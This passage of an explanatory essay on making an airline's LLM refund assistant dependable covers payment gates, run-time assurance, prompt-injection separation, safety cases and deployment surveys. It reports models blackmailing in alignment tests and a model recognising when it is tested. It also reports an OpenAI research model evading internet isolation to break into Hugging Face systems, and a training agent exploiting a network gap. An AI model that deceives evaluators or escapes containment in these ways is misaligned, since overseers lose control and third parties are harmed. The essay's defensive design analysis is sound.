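The same contrast appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. In unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero score may also have come partly from its having become much better at recognising when it was being tested, which the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports. Either way, the score no longer predicted how the model would behave elsewhere. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, says more generally that training on cases like those in a test makes the test less useful as a warning. A developer who fits the refund prompt to 200 saved cases makes those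 cases less useful in the same way.

### Training on a written statement of conduct

The principles behind the advice come from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to target blackmail. The improvement lasted through later rounds of reinforcement learning.

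Written principles may help because examples alone don't show the reason for a decision. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of desired behaviour before training them on examples to imitate. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which statement the documents had discussed. The refund assistant's saved cases are ambiguous in the same way, since a refund refused halfway through a trip doesn't show which rule the airline was applying.

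This supports specification only to a limited extent. The constitution is too general to check most replies against, and training a model on it doesn't guarantee that the model will obey it. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. The 19% is a large improvement but would still be an unacceptable error rate for refunds. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

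Repairs aimed at known failings sometimes work beyond the tests used to develop them, too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten measurable failings, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer conversational audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This weakens the claim that patching a model only improves its test results. But the agents started with failings for which researchers already had good benchmarks, and developers don't always test for such failings. OpenAI, for example, was not checking its releases for flattery before April 2025.

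Lindsey (2026), who works on understanding what happens inside Anthropic's models, is more cautious about the general record. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to notice and therefore harder to patch.

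### When the clock restarts

Repeated patching makes a system reliable when repairs add fewer faults than they remove, when somebody notices most failures, and when the software and its users stay the same for long enough. Mature payment code can meet all three conditions. A refund assistant may meet the first two but not the third, because the period of stability starts over each time its model is replaced. Dingler cites a measurement in which GPT-4's accuracy on a fixed task fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version.

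Suppose the airline changes models every 90 days, after 90,000 requests, and each model brings 30 new faults. If developers repair every fault the first time it causes a failure, without adding new ones, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit at the end of the 90 days is about 1 wrong decision in 8,000. If they notice only 1 wrong decision in 20, the limit is about 1 in 400. To bring that down to 1 in 1,000, the airline could keep each model for more than seven months, which its supplier may not allow. Alternatively, it could audit a random sample of decisions every day, so that it notices at least 1 wrong decision in 8.

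## What can the design around a model guarantee?

When the airline replaces its model, its evidence about the assistant's answers goes out of date. Evidence about the code around the model can stay valid if that code works whatever the model writes. Engineers can therefore treat the model as unpredictable and verify only a small deterministic part that limits what the model can do.

### A simple controller that takes over

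Control engineers used this approach long before language models. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers can analyse fully. The complex controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks its commands and can switch control to the simple one.

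Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The monitor accepts a command from the complex controller only if every state the command could lead to is in $R$. If the machine is in $R$ and the monitor accepts the next command, the machine stays in $R$. If the monitor rejects the command, the simple controller takes over and keeps the machine in $R$. A machine that starts in $R$ therefore never leaves it, whatever commands the complex controller sends.

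For example, a complex program flies a drone towards a fence at up to 10 m/s, and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s². Stopping takes

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 \text{ m}.$$

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone can travel 1 m between checks, so it must start braking 11 m from the fence. The proof holds only if the drone brakes at least as hard as assumed. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the drone needs 12.5 m to stop and crosses the fence.

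In aviation this is called *run-time assurance*, and ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to use it for aircraft functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. Some F-16 fighters have a system in which the pilot is the unpredictable component. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

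For the refund assistant, the simple controller can be a rule to pay nothing and pass the claim to an employee. The airline can still pay the claim later, but it may never recover a wrong payment. Employees can only handle so many claims, though. If they can handle 100 a day and a five-day strike sends them 600 a day, 2,500 claims will be waiting when the strike ends, which is 25 days' work.

### Narrowing what the model can ask for

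A gate has less to check if the model has fewer ways to make a wrong request. Many servers can restrict a model's output to a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines which texts are well formed. At each step, the server removes every token that would break the grammar and rescales the remaining probabilities. If $A$ is the set of tokens still allowed, the new probability of a token $t$ in $A$ is

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)}.$$

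The airline could use this to limit the assistant's decision field to "approve" or "refuse", so that the payment code never receives anything else. However, as Stoica and colleagues point out, structured formats typically describe an output's syntax, not its meaning. A badly chosen grammar can also make decisions worse. Suppose the model gives "ask" a probability of 50%, "approve" 30% and "refuse" 20%. If the grammar leaves out "ask", the chance of approval doubles to 60%. The permitted decisions should therefore include a way to pass the claim on.

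The design of the payment tool can prevent more mistakes. If the tool accepts only a claim number and looks up the fares itself, instead of accepting an amount from the model, the model has no way to propose a wrong amount. An interface is *typed* when it fixes what kind of value each field accepts, such as a date in a single unambiguous format. A typed date prevents the payment code from misreading 05/11, but the model may have misread the customer's message before filling in the field.

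A typed tool doesn't control what the model says in the chat. Stoica and colleagues describe a Chevrolet customer-service chatbot that agreed to sell a late-model car for \$1. They suggest specifying a minimum price and monitoring the offers. A sales tool that took its prices from the stock list would have prevented the sale, though the chatbot could still have promised it.

Permissions limit which records and tools the model can reach. The assistant's access could cover only the signed-in customer's bookings and expire with the conversation, so a mistake about one customer can't affect another. Agents that hand work to other agents need similar limits. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more authorisation violations in some hierarchies, even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

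Engineers can also delay irreversible actions. The airline could hold approved refunds until evening and compare them with the day's bookings before sending them together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of *staging* for agents with irreversible effects, as well as asking for evidence of how often duplicates occur when testers deliberately cause timeouts and restore earlier states. A daily spending cap limits the loss even if every other check fails. If the assistant normally approves 200 refunds a day averaging \$400, or \$80,000 in total, a cap of \$100,000 is the most the airline could lose in a day.

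### The guarantee on a refund

The airline's gate enforces the first four clauses of the refund specification. When the assistant submits a claim number, the gate checks that the signed-in customer bought the ticket, applies the rules on timing and proof of death, and recomputes the amount from the fares. Finally, it checks that the airline hasn't already paid the claim and records the new payment in the same indivisible step, so that two requests arriving together can't both pass the check.

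Let $A(c)$ be the amount that the specification allows on claim $c$, which is zero if the customer doesn't qualify, and let $m$ be anything the model might write. The gate guarantees that

$$\text{paid}(c, m) \in \{0,\, A(c)\} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and every } m,$$

provided that no payment can bypass the gate, the gate's code meets its specification, and the records it reads are true and current.

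This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's error rate. It holds even if the model is wrong half the time, is replaced by its successor, or obeys a hidden instruction in a customer's attachment. The airline has to gather new evidence for the guarantee when it changes the gate, the fare rules or the booking system, but not when its supplier retires a model.

Any of the three conditions can fail, and the sum of their failure probabilities is an upper limit on the remaining risk. If 1 claim in 2,000 has a wrong record behind it, and a bypass or a fault in the gate affects 1 in 10,000, the airline makes wrong payments on at most 6 claims in 10,000. The bypass figure is the hardest to trust, because a capable model may find routes the designers missed.

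In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the model reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software components. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. An airline's assistant has far fewer tools than that model had, but the airline should still list every system that can send money and confirm that the assistant can't reach any of them directly.

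The guarantee also permits an assistant that never pays anyone, because 0 is always in the permitted set. Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad never happens a *safety property*, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a *liveness property*. The gate provides only a safety property. The airline can find customers whom the assistant has wrongly refused by having code calculate $A(c)$ for every claim on file and flag any unpaid claim where $A(c)$ is above zero. The code is then effectively deciding the claims, and the model only has to find the right booking, collect the documents and explain the result, which is probably the better division of labour.

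The gate also doesn't control what the assistant says. If a customer in Moffatt's position has the \$800 and \$830 tickets from the earlier proof and the first flight has left, the gate allows \$330 on the second ticket, even if the assistant has just promised \$650. The assistant should write its reply only after the gate has returned the amount. But if the assistant tells another customer that claims are accepted after travel, as Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt, the gate never runs because nobody requests a payment.

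### Gates tested on an airline agent

Gates weaker than the one above have done well in tests on airline work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested them on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent changes bookings for a simulated customer. The benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left a wrong booking in the database without any error message.

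Four added gates check whether a reservation can be cancelled, whether a baggage change follows the rules, whether the agent is changing the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before altering it. With the gates, the success rate on 50 tasks, each run five times, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks that succeeded on all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. A second experiment with fifteen new runs per task found almost the same gain in the success rate. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate blocked an action.

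The gates varied in accuracy. Across the runs that Reddy and colleagues audited, the cancellation gate blocked 161 requests, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, but 40 of those requests were legitimate. Because a gate is deterministic, it will make the same mistake every time, so the airline has to test its gates on requests that should pass as well as on requests that shouldn't.

In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while those without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gate looked up the facts in the database, so the customer's false information didn't affect its decision. In another task, the gate blocked forbidden actions, but the agent kept trying them and never found a permitted solution.

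The same gates raised GPT-5.2's success from 61.2% to 71.6%, though that result comes from only five runs per task, and the margin of error on the gain extends almost to zero. Reddy and colleagues also tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) offers some independent support, having tested a different gate on the same benchmark with open models. The gate refused 33 requests, most often ineligible cancellations and wrong amounts of compensation. Success rose by 15 percentage points and the rate of wrongful actions fell by 19.

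*Think Before You Act* (2026) checks an agent's drafts with code and a second model, which answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. All eight agents tested improved on the telephone support tasks. On the airline tasks, the share solved in all three runs rose for four agents and fell for two. The check rarely sent back drafts from the stronger models, about one in every twelve runs for Claude Opus 4.6.

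Neither this system nor Reddy and colleagues' would give the airline its guarantee. In *Think Before You Act*, an agent that has used its two revisions can carry out its next proposal unchecked, so that the check never blocks it forever. Reddy and colleagues' gates *fail open*, meaning a request goes through if a gate crashes. These choices make sense for researchers who want agents to finish their tasks, but a payment gate should *fail closed* and pay nothing when it can't complete a check.

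### Keeping documents from giving orders

An assistant that reads customers' attachments needs another kind of separation, which one design provides by dividing the work between two models. The reader model processes the attachment but has no tools and can return only typed values, such as a name and a date. The planner model chooses the actions from the airline's instructions and the customer's request, without access to the attachment. Ordinary code passes the values from the reader to the planner. Text in the attachment can therefore cause a wrong date but can't change which action the planner chooses.

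*Think Before You Act* describes a system called CaMeL that enforces security by separating trusted control flow from untrusted data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also recommends separating data from authority, along with fixed rules on privileges. It advises buyers to ask for both the rate of successful attacks and the rate of useful work under the same permissions, because blocking every action would prevent attacks but leave the agent useless.

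The separation depends on restricting what the reader can pass to the planner. If the reader can return a free-text summary, an instruction in the attachment may still reach the planner. The separation also doesn't detect a forged death certificate, which is why the refund specification leaves that judgement to an employee. Some useful requests don't fit the design because the customer wants the document to determine what happens next, as when a customer uploads a travel agent's letter and asks the assistant to "sort out whatever this needs".

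### What deployed teams do

Companies that run agents already rely heavily on limits of this kind. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in service or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment where automatic checks had to pass before any change went live.

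The teams also restricted their agents' access. One agent that investigates faults has read-only access, so it can write a report for engineers but can't alter the running system. Another has the same permissions as the employee using it. About half of the surveyed agents serve their company's own staff, who can catch mistakes before customers see them.

Human checking was the most common evaluation method. Of the 31 practitioners who answered the question, 74% used it, 52% used a model as judge, and 42% used fixed rules. The study describes this as relying primarily on people, but respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% is weak evidence of how much each team depends on human checking. A person's approval also offers less protection when the agent is usually right and the reviewer stops looking closely.

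Some teams keep an old model running alongside newer ones because upgrading would break a workflow whose prompts, tests and surrounding code depend on how the old model behaves. Fourteen of the 20 teams avoided fine-tuning, and those interviewed complained that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

The data cover April to November 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The sample also includes only systems that reached users, drawn largely from the researchers' own networks. Abandoned projects may have had the same limits, so the study can't show that the limits made these agents succeed. Research prototypes are quite different. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reviewed 100 papers published up to March 2026 and found that 95% of the systems could run fully autonomously. Only 13% had a layer of guardrails, and only 13% had any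 point where a person reviewed the work.

### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device's software, including any model in it, normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to include a *predetermined change control plan* in the original submission instead. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If a later change fits the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission.

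The airline could write such a plan for replacing its model, stating that the gate stays as it is, how many fresh conversations people will grade, and how many errors they will tolerate. Fixing the error limit in advance matters because a team that extends the test after seeing an error has changed its rule. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 reply in 1,000 misstates the policy, the airline can require no errors in about 3,000 conversations or at most one in about 4,750. A good model with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the shorter test only 74% of the time, but the longer one 92%. The extra grading may well be worthwhile to avoid rejecting a good model.

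This kind of plan depends on the manufacturer controlling when its model changes. The airline rents its model from a supplier that can retire it on two months' notice, so the airline needs to have a tested replacement ready and to fall back on employees if no replacement passes the tests.

Aviation has moved more slowly. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, expects developers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can do that for the individual weights in a trained network. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began working together in 2019 on a standard for machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance, also from 2024, covers models whose training ends before approval, and in November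 2025 the agency opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for consultation. For now, the practical approach is to freeze the trained part and put limits around it.

### Safety cases

Industries such as nuclear power combine this kind of evidence in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The refund assistant's safety case would have one branch for payments and another for advice. The payment branch would rest on a proof of the gate, a list of every route to the bank and an audit of the booking records. The advice branch would rest on a sample of graded conversations, which the airline would have to collect again for each new model.

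OpenAI began to adopt safety cases for training its most capable models in autumn 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Several senior managers should review each case, each with the power to veto the run, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

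In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out layers of protection for research, internal use and public release. A model and its safeguards have to pass a review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

An incident on September 20 shows why the speed of the fallback matters. An agent in training used a gap in the network's configuration to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the system that serves the model, so it doesn't depend on researchers adding a stop function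 to their own programs. If the control becomes unavailable, frontier research models stop producing output.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The company's own managers also do the reviewing, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. A manager's veto is worth less if the manager would lose something by using it.

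### What tight limits cost

Limits can make an agent less useful and more expensive. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes agents for maintaining industrial recommendation systems, treats autonomy, predictability and efficiency as goals that compete for the same budget. At Tencent's scale, it puts that budget at three to six person-months of engineering for each new line of business, plus 40 to 80 hours of review a month. At \$200,000 per person-year, the engineering alone would cost the same as 77 to 154 wrong refunds of \$650. The project's quality checks are still team conventions rather than enforced requirements, so an engineer in a hurry can skip them.

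Limits are easier to justify for refund payments, because the permitted actions are few and the rules are already written down. Reddy and colleagues also found that a limit can make an agent more successful, because blocking a forbidden change gives the agent a chance to find a permitted one. In their retail test, the extra gates added no benefit because the tools already enforced the rules, and a bug in one gate blocked some valid requests.

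### Harms in the wording

The objection from content is harder to answer. *PROBE* (2026) describes a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies, 16 of which deterministic code could check. The other four initially needed a model's judgement: mentioning premium options, suggesting a round trip, obtaining the customer's explicit confirmation and not disclosing internal pricing. The policies were designed with automatic checks in mind, so code could probably check a smaller share of a real airline's policies.

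Another model can check some of the rest. *PolicyGuard* (2026) places a verifier between the agent and its tools. The verifier reads the whole conversation before each change and blocks the change if, for example, the agent hasn't offered insurance or obtained confirmation. This covers rules about steps that no database records, but the verifier is itself a language model, so it lowers the airline's error rate without guaranteeing that the agent follows the rules. It also runs only when the agent tries to change something, so it can miss misleading advice that leads to no change.

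The airline could instead limit customers' losses from wrong statements by promising to honour whatever the assistant says, up to a fixed amount. With 1,000 conversations a day, 1 misstatement in 1,000 and \$650 at stake each time, this would cost at most about \$237,000 a year, or about \$24,000 if one in ten of the misinformed customers acted on the mistake. Many misstatements would then become a financial loss that the airline can insure against or budget for. The promise doesn't help the woman whose father is in hospital if the assistant persuades her to wait for the cheaper fare and he dies before she arrives.
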